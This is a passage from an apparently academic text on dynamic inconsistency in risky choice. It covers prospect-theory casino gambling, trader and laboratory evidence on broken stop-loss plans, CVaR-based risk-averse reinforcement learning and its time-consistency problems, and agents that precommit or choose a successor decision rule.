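where w⁺ is the weighting function for gains and w⁻ the one for losses. The second condition means that he must underweight the likely small loss. With the 1992 estimates, p can be as high as 7.2%, so the tempting gambles need not be freakishly skewed.

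If wealth moves continuously, the gambler can create such a gamble by planning to stop when he is down 5 cents or up 95 cents. In a fair game he reaches the upper limit first 5% of the time, which gives the gamble above. But when he is down 5 cents, he can make the same kind of plan from his new position, and he likes it just as much. He keeps making plans to stop, but stopping never looks best to him. In a casino that takes a cut, he goes bankrupt almost surely.

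Expected utility doesn't produce this result even with an extreme taste for risk. Ebert and Strack prove that an expected-utility maximiser whose utility grows no faster than exponentially will stop playing some gambles that lose money quickly enough and vary little.

They regard the conclusion that the gambler never stops more as an objection to the theory than as a prediction about people. The theory also implies that he would never exercise an option to buy a share, even when doing so immediately would bring a sure profit, and would never sell a share he owned. So the theory could not explain, as Barberis thought it might, why investors tend to sell shares that have risen and keep those that have fallen (the *disposition effect*).

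Barberis's gambler stops because his casino offers only even bets. He needs several rounds to build a small chance of a large gain, and near the end too few rounds remain. Ebert and Strack replaced the even bets with bets on a single number at French roulette, which win one time in 37. A gambler whose preferences match the 1992 estimates then never stops voluntarily, however few or many rounds he has. Their result is less plausible for someone playing blackjack at $10,000 a hand, where each bet is large and nearly even.

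Both models had allowed only certain kinds of plan. Barberis's gambler decides whether to keep playing based on how many rounds he has played and how much he has won or lost. *Path-Dependent and Randomized Strategies in Barberis’ Casino Gambling Model* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2016) showed that a gambler who can commit to a plan may do strictly better if it also depends on the order of his wins and losses, or on a coin toss. This is possible because his preferences need not satisfy betweenness, so he may prefer a mixture of two plans to either one. *A Casino Gambling Model Under Cumulative Prospect Theory* gives a method for computing such plans when the gambler has a deadline and can randomise.

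Allowing path-dependent and random plans does not weaken the never-stopping result for a naive gambler. He stops only if no plan for continuing looks better than leaving, so having more plans to choose from can only give him more reasons to stay, and he is at least as likely to chase his losses. The added plans do change what a committed gambler does and how well he does by his own standards.

### Traders who set their own limits

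An ordinary record of bets is not enough to test the casino model's prediction, because it shows what people did but not what they had planned. Someone who sells after a gain, for example, may have planned to do so all along.

In *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* (2023; later version in the *American Economic Review*, 2025), Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues studied a brokerage that required traders to state a plan whenever they opened a position, by setting a gain and a loss at which it would close automatically. Traders could move these limits later or close the position by hand. The data cover 187,521 traders in more than 150 countries between June 2013 and August 2015. They mostly bet on exchange rates, usually with borrowed money, and half of the positions lasted less than 3.6 hours.

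Among traders, 46% usually set the loss limit closer than the gain limit, 32% usually did the reverse, and 22% usually left the two at equal distances, which was the brokerage's default.

Traders most often responded to a loss by moving the loss limit further away, and to a gain by closing the position by hand before it reached the gain limit. They behaved almost the same way with positions they had opened with a loss-exit plan. After allowing for borrowed money, the median position began with a gain limit 3.94 percentage points further away than its loss limit, but by the time it closed, the loss limit was 5.46 percentage points further away than the gain limit.

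Heimer and colleagues used past price movements to estimate what returns would have been if traders had kept their original limits. The estimated returns had a mild positive skew of 0.3, while the actual returns had a negative skew of −3.29. Traders closed fewer than 40% of their positions at a loss, but those losses were much larger than the gains.

This is good evidence that traders revise their plans in a consistent direction, but weaker evidence about why. The traders knew they could move the limits, so some may not have meant them very seriously. A trader may also have thought that a falling currency was about to recover. The data do not show what traders believed, although the short holding times make news a less likely explanation for the changes, and experienced traders behaved much like beginners.

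The traders' market was close to the one in which Ebert and Strack's naive gambler never sells, because prices moved in small steps and traders could place limits wherever they liked. Yet these traders sold readily when they were ahead. The records therefore show that people stop particular gambles at points where the naive agent in the theorem would continue. They do not show that people stop gambling, since a trader who closes one position can open another an hour later.

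### Plans that people cannot change

Heimer and colleagues then ran a series of experiments with 2,621 participants, who knew all the odds. They recruited 295 of these participants online for the main experiment. Each bet was an even chance of doubling or losing 50 cents.

The experimenters randomly assigned participants to three groups of nearly equal size. In the first, people could accept or refuse one bet. In the second, they could make up to 26 bets in a row and stop after any of them. The third group faced the same sequence but had to set a gain limit and a loss limit before deciding whether to start. These limits were binding, so participants had an incentive to state the plan they wanted.

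Of those in the third group who started, 84% set a tighter limit on losses than on gains and 7.4% did the opposite. On average, the gain limit was more than three times the loss limit. In a fair game without a deadline, someone who sets such limits reaches the gain limit first about one time in four, so they are choosing frequent small losses and less frequent, larger gains.

The second group, who could decide as they went along, did the opposite. They were over 20 percentage points more likely to continue after losing the first bet than after winning it. Since chance alone decided that bet, the difference must be a response to winning or losing. The two groups' overall results also looked different.

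| | Chance of finishing behind | Chance of finishing ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Binding limits | 48.6% | 39.5% |
| Free to stop at any time | 35.8% | 48.1% |

The first row comes from simulating the plans many times, and the second shows what happened to the participants. Playing without commitment made people more likely to end up ahead, but those who ended up behind tended to lose more.

A weakness of this design is that the planners and the free players are different people. Fewer people in the second group chose to start, so those who did may have had unusual tastes. Heimer and colleagues checked this by assuming that, at worst, everyone who stayed out would have set a tight loss limit. They then removed that many loss-exit planners from the third group, and the difference remained statistically significant. A separate experiment collected plans and choices from the same people and found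 similar departures from their plans.

Some participants might have thought that a clever stopping rule could beat a fair game. In another test, the experimenters told some people that every strategy had an average gain of zero. About 96% of them started playing, almost the same share as among those who were not told this.

The results fit prospect theory better than its rivals. Expected utility gives no reason to switch, and Heimer and colleagues argue that a rank-dependent rule with no reference point cannot produce this pattern either. Impatience of the kind Strotz studied would not explain why people break their plans in opposite directions after gains and after losses. To check that skewness attracted people, the researchers offered another group a choice of a single gamble with the odds that the planners' limits would have produced, one with the odds that the free players ended up with,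 or a certain payment. Most people chose the gamble based on the planners' limits.

Earlier experiments mostly agree on the direction in which people departed from their plans, but not on what they planned. Heimer and colleagues report two studies in which people planned to bet more after a gain than after a loss, and one, by Rachel Barkan and Jerome Busemeyer, in which they planned the opposite. In all three, people actually took more risk after a loss than after a gain. But these studies had only two rounds, and either forced people to take the first bet or let them revise their plans. Two rounds leave little room for skewness to build up, so the casino model gives little basis for predicting what people would plan.

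Other experiments have found that people take less risk after losing. Alex Imas, who co-wrote the trader study, proposed in 2016 that the effect of a loss depends on whether it is final. In his account, people with an open position think they could still win the money back, but once they have paid, they treat the lower sum as their new starting point. If this is right, gamblers would chase their losses less in a casino that settled every bet in cash than in one that kept a running total, even at the same odds.

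### Which requirement people give up

A casino visitor wins or loses money between making a plan and carrying it out, but the agent in Raiffa's tree changes its mind merely because it has reached the choice point, without winning or losing anything. Robin Cubitt, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden tested people in this simpler situation in 1998.

They used the *common-ratio problem*, which also comes from Allais and has the same structure as McClennen's example. Many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a 33/34 chance of $2,500, but prefer the chance of $2,500 when both probabilities are reduced to about a third.

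As with Allais's two choices, a chain of small changes connects the pair, and each step relies on one principle. Two of the four principles are reduction and separability, which is another name for consequentialism. The other two are:

- *Timing independence*: people choose the same way after an earlier risk as they would if they had to commit themselves before it.
- *Frame independence*: they choose the same way whether they are committing to a plan in a tree or picking between the two-stage gambles that those plans amount to.

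According to Heimer and colleagues' account of the experiment, only timing independence failed. People who had to commit in advance chose differently from people who decided later. This failure of dynamic consistency counts against both resolute choice and the recursive agent as descriptions of the typical person, because a resolute person would have violated separability instead, and a recursive person would have violated reduction.

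The experiment could not distinguish naive people from sophisticated ones, because both choose the same way once they reach the choice point. A finding that reduction held in this problem may not generalize, since Etchart-Vincent reports that people often violate it in other experiments.

Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, asked the same question about bets with unknown probabilities. They tested 157 people in Rotterdam with a bag of 200 cards, half odd-numbered and half even-numbered. Each half had 33 red cards and 67 that were blue or yellow, with the same unknown mix in both halves. A bet on the right colour won €10.

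Before learning anything about the card drawn, each person chose which colour to bet on if its number was odd and which if it was even. Choosing red both times wins with 66 cards out of 200. Choosing blue for odd and yellow for even wins with 67, whatever the mix of blue and yellow, because each blue card missing from the odd half means an extra yellow card in the even half. Someone who dislikes unknown probabilities should therefore prefer this hedge to red.

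The experimenters then revealed whether the number was odd or even and asked for a new choice. If it was odd, a bet on blue was no longer a hedge, because the chance of blue could be anything from 1% to 67%, while the chance of red was 33%. An ambiguity-averse person who considers only what can still happen will therefore switch to red, and one who keeps the plan will stay with blue. The experimenters also offered a separate bet on a bag with no odd or even numbers, to see how each person chose without any history.

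Bleichrodt and colleagues classified 51 people as ambiguity averse and 66 as ambiguity neutral. In the averse group, 47% violated dynamic consistency and 26% violated consequentialism. In the neutral group, 21% violated each.

The overall figures understate how often ambiguity-averse people change their minds. Eighteen of them passed both tests by betting on red before and after the announcement, but only because they had started with a plan slightly worse than the hedge. The hedge is harder to see, and missing it cost only about 5 cents on average. Of the 22 averse people who chose the hedge, 17 switched to red after the announcement and four kept to their plan. In an earlier experiment, Adam Dominiak, Peter Duersch and Jean-Philippe Lefort asked participants to imagine receiving information instead of giving it to them, and also found that participants gave up dynamic consistency more often.

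The experiment has three limits. Participants did not know that a second choice was coming, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have planned around it. The test of consequentialism is also valid only if they saw the two bags as equally uncertain, although different people had filled them. Finally, each participant was paid for only one decision, named in an envelope sealed at the start. Someone who switched to red was not necessarily abandoning the earlier plan, which would still determine their payment if it was the decision in the envelope. Even a person determined to keep real commitments could have treated the later question as a separate bet.

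Even so, both experiments, one with known odds and the other with unknown odds, suggest that most people who depart from expected utility choose based on what can still happen. This supports describing people as naive or sophisticated agents, whether or not resolute choice is good advice.

### Who sees it coming

Heimer and colleagues' experiment gives a way to tell naive people from sophisticated ones. In the casino model, a naive person starts whether or not the limits are binding, and a sophisticated one starts only if they are. Participants were 13 percentage points more likely to start when they could commit themselves. The number of decisions does not explain this, because people offered a single bet had the fewest decisions to make and were the least likely to accept. People also did not find setting limits the easier task. At least some apparently knew they would not stick to a plan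 on their own.

John Hey and Gianna Lotito reached a less favourable conclusion in *Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?* (2009). They recorded subjects' choices in decision trees and the values subjects put on those trees, and used both to sort the subjects into types. Most were naive or resolute, with slightly more naive than resolute, and very few were sophisticated.

The two studies' results differ partly because they measure different things. Hey and Lotito's sophisticated subjects have to work backwards through a decision tree and choose accordingly. Heimer and colleagues' participants only have to feel safer with a binding limit, which takes less foresight and might come from experience with gambling. Heimer and colleagues also compare groups, so their result shows that some people value commitment but not which ones. The resolute subjects are harder to reconcile with the 1998 result,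 but a group in which many people change their minds will fail timing independence on average even if a sizeable minority keep their plans. Only a study that classifies individuals can find that minority.

People's foresight is clearly limited. In another version of the gambling experiment, participants set limits that they could ignore when they reached them. They were as likely to start gambling as people with binding limits, but most then broke their plans in the usual direction. They seem to have treated a stated intention as a commitment. Brokers routinely offer such movable limits, and Heimer and colleagues worry that these limits draw some people into risks they would otherwise have avoided. A European rule that requires firms to report large losses to investors has a similar weakness, because it encourages people to think about a loss limit without holding them to one.

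Whether breaking the plan harms the gambler depends on which preference we take as the standard. Heimer and colleagues presented the same choices in different ways to see which decisions better reflected what people wanted, and concluded that the original plan did. By that standard, chasing losses harms the gambler. He and Zhou (2021), in *Who Are I*, are more cautious. They say there is no common measure for ranking naive, committed and sophisticated agents, and point to a model of impatience in which the sophisticated agent does worse in the long run than the naive one.

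The casino visitor goes in only because he gives a one-in-32 chance four times the weight it should have, so his plan is not an obvious standard of good sense. A friend might help him by holding him to his loss limit, but would help him more by talking him out of going.

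## A learning system built to limit its worst results

An engineer who builds a reinforcement learning system can choose both the system's goal and what it remembers, whereas a gambler's friend has to work with the tastes the gambler already has. The system acts, receives a numerical reward after each action, and gradually learns a *policy*, a rule for what to do in each situation. The goal is usually to get the highest expected total reward.

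A system with good average results can still cause rare disasters. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, give the example of a surgical system that looks for the shortest path to an organ but should avoid paths too close to an artery or a nerve. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, note that researchers have applied risk-averse learning to problems including self-driving cars, HIV treatment and the timing of liver transplants.

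Much of this work uses conditional value at risk (CVaR). CVaR at level α is the average result over the worst fraction α of cases. At 100% it is the ordinary average, and as the level falls towards zero it approaches the worst possible result, so a designer can set the system's caution with one number. Bank regulators also rely on it.

Value at risk, an older measure, is the result at the edge of the worst share, so it doesn't reflect how bad results get beyond that point. Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, compare an action that loses 0.5 for certain with one that loses either nothing or 2, with equal probability. At the 50% level, the second action has a value at risk of 0, so it is better by that measure, but its CVaR is 2, so the first action is better by CVaR.

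CVaR is a case of risk-weighted utility. Its weighting function r(p) is zero until p reaches 1 − α, then rises in a straight line to 1. A designer who adopts it therefore gives up the independence axiom, and can expect the system to have trouble keeping its plans.

### A reversal at the 75% level

Suppose a system maximises its average reward over the worst 75% of cases. Its task starts with a coin toss. Heads gives a reward of 0 and ends the task. After tails, the system chooses between a certain reward of 3.5 and an even chance of 10 or 1.

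At the outset, the worst 75% of cases are all the heads cases (50%) and the worse half of the tails cases (25%). The safe plan therefore scores (0.50 × 0 + 0.25 × 3.5)/0.75, or 1.17. The plan to gamble scores only 0.33, because the worse half of the tails cases pay 1, and the cases that pay 10 are in the best 25%, which don't count.

If the coin lands tails and the system starts afresh, it averages over the worst 75% of the remaining cases. These now include half of the cases that pay 10, so the gamble scores (0.50 × 1 + 0.25 × 10)/0.75 = 4, and the system abandons its safe plan.

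| | Safe option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| At the outset, worst 75% | 1.17 | 0.33 |
| After tails, worst 75% | 3.5 | 4 |
| After tails, worst 50% | 3.5 | 1 |

The right level after tails is 50%, rather than 75% again. Heads accounts for 50 of the 75 percentage points, and the remaining 25 cover half of the tails cases. At 50%, the gamble scores 1, and the system keeps to its plan.

The right level after tails depends on what heads would have paid. If heads had paid 20, every tails case would be in the worst 75%, and the right level would be 100%. The system should then gamble, since the gamble pays 5.5 on average. As with Machina's rule, what the system should do now depends on a prize it can no longer win.

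A test at a single level could miss the problem. In the original tree, the reversal happens at levels between about 69% and 85%. At 90%, the system prefers the gamble both before and after the toss.

### Why ordinary learning methods go wrong

Most reinforcement learning algorithms rely on *dynamic programming*. They estimate the value of each later situation and use those estimates to judge earlier actions. This works for expected reward because the overall average equals the average of the later averages.

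CVaR lacks this property. An algorithm that applied the 75% rule at each step would value the tails branch at 4, because the gamble is better there. It would then value an even chance of 0 or 4 at 1.33. The safe option scores only 1.17 by the same method, so the algorithm would recommend the gamble, even though its real score is 0.33.

Foresight would not solve this either. A sophisticated system would expect to gamble after tails, so it would take a sure 1 instead of tossing the coin, if offered the choice. It would give up the safe plan, worth 1.17, only because it could not rely on itself to follow that plan.

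### Making the step-by-step score the goal

One remedy is to let the step-by-step calculation define the goal. *Nested* risk measures do this by valuing a task from its end backwards, as the recursive agent does. *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes* derives dynamic programming equations for such measures, both for tasks with a fixed end and for endless tasks with discounted rewards.

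A system with this goal plans to gamble after tails and does so. But it no longer maximises the average of its worst 75% of cases, and no one could obtain its score of 1.33 by running the system many times and averaging the bad runs.

The score can also be too cautious. Suppose a game pays 8 unless two coin tosses both land tails. The average of the worst 75% of outcomes is 5.33. The nested measure values the game at 2.67 after a first tails, and at 4.44 before either toss. A designer may have a good reason to care about the worst 75% of complete runs, as a regulator or an insurer might, but has no obvious reason to care about the nested value.

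### Remembering a threshold

Bäuerle and Ott keep the original goal and add a memory. They start from another way to write CVaR, which for rewards is

CVaR = the highest value, over all s, of s − E[max(s − X, 0)]/α.

Here X is the total reward and s is a threshold. The expectation is the average shortfall below s, where any result above s counts as a shortfall of zero. The system can then find its best policy as follows.

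1. Choose a threshold s and store it alongside the system's description of its situation.
2. After each reward, subtract the reward from s. If later rewards count for less, divide by the discount factor as well.
3. Find the policy with the smallest expected shortfall at the end. Since this is an ordinary expectation, dynamic programming works.
4. Repeat for other thresholds, and keep the threshold and policy that give the highest value in the formula.

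In the coin example, the best threshold is 3.5. After tails, the sure 3.5 leaves no shortfall, while the gamble leaves an expected shortfall of 1.25, so the system takes the safe option. A threshold above 6 would make it gamble, but no such threshold scores more than 0.33 at the start.

Once the threshold is set, the system maximises expected utility. Its utility rises with each unit of reward up to 3.5 and is flat after that. Bäuerle and Ott point out that a designer could choose a threshold instead of a risk level and would then have no inconsistency to explain. The system departs from expected utility only in step 4, which uses the whole tree, including the heads branch, to set the threshold.

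*Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) describes the memory in similar terms. CVaR applies to the entire distribution of results as it looked at the start, and the system uses the stored number to determine how its present action will affect that distribution. Later researchers have used the same device for other utility functions and for *spectral* risk measures, which average CVaR over several levels.

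Because part of the utility function is flat, CVaR can fail to rule out a pointless loss. In another of Bäuerle and Ott's examples, a system judged on its worst 50% of cases takes a first step with two equally likely results. One leads to an unavoidable loss of 1 in the next and final period. The other lets the system choose between no loss and a loss of 0.5 that brings no benefit. The cases with a loss of 1 make up the worst half either way, so at the outset CVaR is the same whether or not the plan includes the pointless loss. A designer would want to break such ties, for instance by giving a little weight to the ordinary average.

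Learning can suffer for the same reason. *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (2026) notes that a standard way of improving a CVaR policy gives zero weight to every trial run that ends above the estimated cutoff for the worst share. At the 5% level, about 95 runs in 100 contribute nothing. The threshold method also scores the system only at the end of a run, so it gives little guidance about which earlier action helped. According to *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026), designers have often capped rewards or used specially designed training schedules to get around such difficulties.

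### Remembering a risk level

The threshold can be any number, so the system has to learn what to do for a very wide range of thresholds. In 2015 Yinlam Chow and co-authors proposed storing the risk level instead, which always lies between 0 and 1. They also hoped that one round of training would produce a policy that was best at every starting level.

The idea builds on the correction in the coin example, where the 75% level becomes 100% after heads and 50% after tails, which average to 75%. For any fixed plan, CVaR equals the lowest score that any permissible division of the level between the branches can produce. Georg Pflug and Alois Pichler had already proved a result of this kind, and Hau and colleagues confirm it with a new proof.

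Chow and co-authors went further and chose the best action separately for each level. Several later papers adopted the method, and researchers applied it to the motion of automated vehicles. Hau and colleagues showed in 2023 that the method can fail, no matter how finely the algorithm divides the levels.

In their counterexample, the level is 50%, so a plan's score is the average of its worst half of cases. The system starts in one of two equally likely states. The second state always pays 10. In the first, a safe action pays 0, and a risky action loses 50 with probability 0.4 and pays 100 with probability 0.6. Planning the safe action scores 0, and planning the risky one scores −14. The best possible score is therefore 0, but the 2015 method gives 4.

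To see why, let z be the weight on the first state in the calculation. Dividing the level between the states is equivalent to choosing z.

| Action in the first state | Score for a given z | Lowest score over all z |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 10 − 10z | 0, at z = 1 |
| Risky | the larger of 10 − 60z and 90z − 50 | −14, at z = 0.4 |
| Whichever is better for each z | the higher of the two scores | 4, at z = 0.6 |

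A plan must specify one action, and CVaR then takes the lowest score for that action across the values of z. The 2015 method reverses the order, so the action can depend on z. When z is 1, the safe action scores 0, but the method replaces it with the risky action, which scores 40, and so leaves out the safe plan's worst case. No system can carry out this switch, because z is part of the calculation and cannot be observed. At z = 0.6 the two actions tie, so an algorithm could recommend the one whose true score is −14.

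The order makes no difference for value at risk, because this measure can be written as a maximum over the divisions instead of a minimum. Hau and colleagues prove that a corrected decomposition works for it. But a designer who uses value at risk is again relying on a measure that ignores the size of the worst losses.

Godbout and Durand found that the method can overestimate a policy's CVaR but never underestimates it. A designer who relies on the method may therefore think a policy is safer than it is.

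They also showed that, among policies that do not randomise, no repair could deliver one policy for all levels. Their proof uses a small problem with three possible actions in one of the states, where the best plan takes a different action for each starting level of 25%, 50% and 75%. The calculation assigns that state a level of 50% in all three cases, so a policy that sees only the state and the level must take the same action each time. They advise designers to train a separate policy for each level of interest, as the threshold method does.

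The threshold method is therefore the one that has held up. The 2023 result does not affect it, and recent work still builds on it. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026), for example, uses it in a system that learns what to value from people's partly unreliable judgements. The system stores a threshold and subtracts each reward from it.

Some tasks don't require the system to update a memory as it goes. *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* considers a system that decides only when to stop and receives a single reward when it does. Because no rewards accumulate before then, the threshold stays fixed, and the system can act on its present situation alone.

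### Risk measures that need no memory

A designer might prefer a risk measure that keeps its plans without any of this machinery. Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, worked out which ones do. Their risk measures give each uncertain result X a number at every date t, written ρₜ(X), and higher numbers mean more risk. They impose these conditions:

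- **Normalisation:** a result of zero has zero risk.
- **Cash invariance:** adding an amount already known at date t lowers the risk by exactly that amount.
- **Monotonicity:** a result that is at least as good in every case has no more risk.
- **Law invariance:** at the outset, risk depends only on the probabilities of the possible results.
- **Relevance:** any possible loss, however unlikely, counts as a risk.
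- **Time consistency:** replacing a result by its later assessment does not change its risk at the outset.

They assume that results are bounded and that fresh randomness, fine enough to produce any probability, arrives at every date. A risk measure then meets all the conditions if and only if, for some number γ,

ρₜ(X) = (1/γ) ln Eₜ[exp(−γX)],

where Eₜ is the expectation given what is known at date t. This is the *entropic* risk measure. At γ = 0 it becomes minus the expected result, and as γ grows without limit it approaches the worst possible loss. Negative values of γ describe a taste for risk.

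CVaR meets every condition except time consistency. Kupper and Schachermayer also show that only γ = 0 and the worst-case limit give a measure that is averse or neutral to risk and doubles when all the stakes double. These two cases are CVaR at 100% and 0%, respectively. CVaR at any level in between produces a reversal in some problem.

Minimising entropic risk is the same as maximising expected utility with the exponential utility function u(x) = 1 − exp(−γx), where γ is above zero. The *certainty equivalent* of a gamble X is the sure amount c that has the same expected utility, so exp(−γc) = E[exp(−γX)]. Taking logarithms gives c = −(1/γ) ln E[exp(−γX)], which is the entropic measure with its sign reversed, so minimising the measure maximises the certainty equivalent and therefore expected utility. Economists call this attitude to risk constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA, and some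 researchers have proposed training AI systems towards it.

The coin example shows it at work. The figures are certainty equivalents.

| γ | Gamble after tails (safe option: 3.5) | Plan to gamble | Safe plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.52 | 2.01 | 1.60 |
| 0.5 | 2.36 | 0.85 | 1.07 |

The less cautious system gambles and the more cautious one does not, but each makes the same choice before and after the toss.

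Cash invariance singles out the exponential function. In a companion theorem, Kupper and Schachermayer drop cash invariance, strengthen monotonicity and add some continuity conditions. The measures that satisfy the new conditions are the certainty equivalents of all continuous, strictly increasing utility functions. So law invariance and time consistency lead to expected utility, much as in Hammond's theorem, where reduction plays the role that law invariance plays here.

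*Law-invariant BSDEs and dynamic risk measures* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about *shortfall* risk measures, which use a function to set how much a loss of each size matters. If that function is strictly increasing, the measure is time-consistent only when the function is linear or exponential.

The original proof used an infinite series of dates, but Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026), in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, prove that two periods are enough, so the result also applies to short tasks. They also show that if risk may depend on when information arrives as well as on the final probabilities, then, under a mild continuity condition, the time-consistent measures that never ignore rare losses are exactly the nested ones. A designer can use CVaR at every step of a nested measure, as long as two tasks with the same final odds may receive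 different scores.

The threshold method falls outside the theorem in another way. Beiglböck and colleagues show that monotonicity and cash invariance together imply that an assessment made on one branch cannot depend on the payoffs on any other, which is a form of consequentialism. The choices of a system with a stored threshold do depend on those payoffs, since changing the payoff on heads from 0 to 20 changes what it does after tails.

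A drawback of the entropic measure is that the degree of caution, γ, has to stay fixed. *Dynamic risk measures* (2010) shows that the measure is time-consistent if γ is constant, but if γ falls over time, it guarantees only a weaker property: the system will not accept today what it is certain to reject tomorrow. A designer who makes a robot less cautious as it gains experience could therefore reintroduce some changes of plan.

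Choices also depend on the size of the stakes, because multiplying every reward by five has the same effect as multiplying γ by five. A system with γ = 0.1 chooses the even chance of 10 or 1 over a sure 3.5, but chooses a sure 17.5 over an even chance of 50 or 5. A CVaR system would treat the two choices alike. A designer who wants choices to stay the same when all rewards are multiplied by the same amount, and also wants to limit how bad the worst share of complete runs can be, has to give the system a memory.

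## The agent that can bind or rewrite its later self

If the designer leaves out such a memory, an agent that foresees its own change of mind has a reason to find a substitute. It can buy a contract that removes a later option. If it is a computer program, it may be able to rewrite the part of itself that will make the later choice.

### What a binding contract is worth

To bind itself, an agent will give up at most the value of its best plan minus the value of the best plan it would carry out unbound, both judged at the outset. In the small coin-toss tree, this is 1.39 − 1.28 = 0.11. In the Allais tree with a fixed prize of $1 million, the best plan is worth 1 and the plan the agent would carry out unbound is worth 0.9901, so it will give up to 0.0099 of utility to remove the later gamble. An expected-utility maximiser would give up nothing in either tree, because it carries out its best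 plan without being bound.

This price is small, but the agent's earlier and later preferences differ greatly. An agent that has bound itself and then reaches the choice point values the forbidden gamble at 1.653 and the million at 1, so it would pay up to 0.653 to be released. A trader could sell it the commitment before the draw and a release afterwards. A sophisticated agent would foresee buying the release, so it would pay nothing for the commitment. Precommitment has to hold when the agent most wants to escape it. A fine of more than 0.653 for gambling would work as well as making the gamble impossible, and the agent would never have to pay it.

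### Planning backwards

To find out which plan it will carry out, the sophisticated agent starts at the end of the tree.

1. At each final choice point, it works out which option it will prefer on arrival, counting only what can still happen.
2. It deletes the other options there.
3. It moves back one choice point and works out the overall odds of each plan that remains.
4. It keeps the plan it will prefer at that point, deletes the others, and repeats until it reaches the first choice.

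Unlike the recursive agent, which also works backwards, the sophisticated agent still accepts reduction, because step 3 uses overall odds.

This method has trouble with ties. Suppose the later gamble were a 70.7% chance of $5 million, and the agent would value it at exactly 1, the same as the million, when it reached the choice. It could then take either option, but at the outset it values a plan to take the million at 1 and a plan to gamble at about 0.943. Theorists often assume that the later self breaks ties in the earlier self's favour. An agent that doubted this could promise itself a tiny reward for taking the million.

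An extra option can also leave a sophisticated agent worse off. The Allais tree would be worth 1 to it without the gamble. An expected-utility maximiser is never worse off for having an extra option, because it can rely on itself to ignore any it doesn't want.

If the agent cannot buy a precommitment, foresight helps only if it has another option before the point where it would abandon its plan. The side offer in the coin-toss tree is such an option, but the basic Allais tree has none.

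Edi Karni and Zvi Safra applied this kind of planning to auctions in papers published around 1990. To see why it matters there, suppose the item for sale is a ticket with an even chance of paying $100. The bidder's utility equals dollars and r(p) = p², so it values the ticket at $25. Its only rival is equally likely to drop out at $15 or at $28.

Staying in until the rival drops out is worth $1.88 to the bidder at the outset, while staying in at $15 but dropping out if the price keeps rising is worth −$1.25. The bidder would like to follow the first plan, but once the price has passed $15 it will not pay $28 for a ticket worth $25. It foresees this and stays out of the auction, although it would buy the same ticket in a shop for $15.

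A sealed-bid auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid would solve this bidder's problem, because the bidder could write down $30 and would then be unable to withdraw. An expected-utility maximiser would do equally well in either auction, but this bidder would pay up to $1.88 to use the sealed-bid one.

### Choosing a successor

Suppose that, before the draw in the Allais tree, the agent can write the rule its successor will use at the choice point. It judges each possible successor by the overall odds that would result. A successor that takes the million gives the agent a prospect worth 1, and one that gambles gives it a prospect worth 0.9901. If the agent leaves the rule alone, its successor will gamble, so the agent has a reason to rewrite the rule.

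An agent that violates independence might turn itself into an expected-utility maximiser in order to keep its plan, but here it would also have to change its utility function. An expected-utility maximiser with the agent's own utilities of 0, 1 and 2 values the later gamble at 1.818 and takes it. It would act consistently, but it would follow a different plan from the one the agent wanted to keep.

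Machina showed in 1982 how to find one. He assumed that preferences are smooth, so that a small change in the probabilities changes a plan's value almost in proportion. Let V be the value of a plan, and let Uᵢ be the rate at which V rises as outcome i becomes more likely. If the agent mixes a small share ε of another plan Q into its plan P, then

V(mixture) ≈ V(P) + ε × (expected U under Q − expected U under P).

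Suppose P is the best of all the available plans and all mixtures of them. Then mixing a little of any other available plan Q into P cannot raise V, so Q cannot have a higher expected U than P. P therefore also maximises expected U. Machina called U the *local utility function* at P.

For the agent with r(p) = p², write p₁ for the chance of $1 million and p₂ for the chance of $5 million. Then

V = (p₁ + p₂)² + p₂².

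The rates of increase are 0 for nothing, 2(p₁ + p₂) for $1 million, and 2(p₁ + p₂) + 2p₂ for $5 million. Under the safe plan, p₁ is 1 and p₂ is 0, which gives utilities of 0, 2 and 2. Subtracting 1 from each gives the fitted utilities, −1, 1 and 1. This changes no choices and makes the plan's expected utility equal its risk-weighted value. At the choice point, the successor values the gamble at 10/11 − 1/11 ≈ 0.818 and the million at 1, so it takes the million.

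The condition about mixtures is necessary. Suppose the mother with one treat can give it to either child or use a draw that gives Abigail a 40% chance. The draw is the best of these three options, with a V of 0.24 against 0 for giving the treat outright to either child. But Abigail's chance is below one half, so V rises as it increases, and the fitted utility function favours her. A successor that maximised that function would give her the treat outright. The draw was not the best of all mixtures, because mixing it with some chance of giving Abigail the treat outright would be fairer. The agent with r(p) = p² never has this problem, since it never prefers a mixture of two plans to the better one.

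One fitted utility function can work for several trees if the agent knows how likely it is to face each. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent enters the Allais tree with the $1 million fixed prize or the small coin-toss tree. The best plan for the combined tree, worth 1.080, is to gamble in the first and take the million after tails in the second, the reverse of what the agent would plan if it faced each tree alone. The fitted utilities are in the ratio 0 : 1 : 1.30, and a successor with these utilities makes both choices as planned.

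So the claim that agents become expected-utility maximisers has some truth in it, because an agent that could list every choice it would ever face, with the probabilities, could safely let a suitably fitted maximiser make them all, apart from ties.

### Surprises and ties

The fitted utilities reflect how small changes to one particular plan affect its value, rather than what the agent wants overall. The successor with utilities −1, 1 and 1 is indifferent between $1 million and $5 million because the safe plan gives no chance of $5 million, and p² is flat at zero, so adding a small chance of it adds almost no value. This indifference does no harm in the decision tree the agent foresaw. But if someone unexpectedly offers $5 million in place of the $1 million at the choice point, the successor has no reason to accept.

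The mother's plan can fail because of a tie. At an even chance, a small change in Abigail's chance neither raises nor lowers V, so the mother's fitted successor is indifferent between the children. It might respect the toss, or it might give Abigail the treat whichever way the coin lands. No other utility function over who gets the treat would do better, because the successor faces the same choice after heads as after tails, and an expected-utility maximiser can choose differently in the two cases only if it is indifferent.

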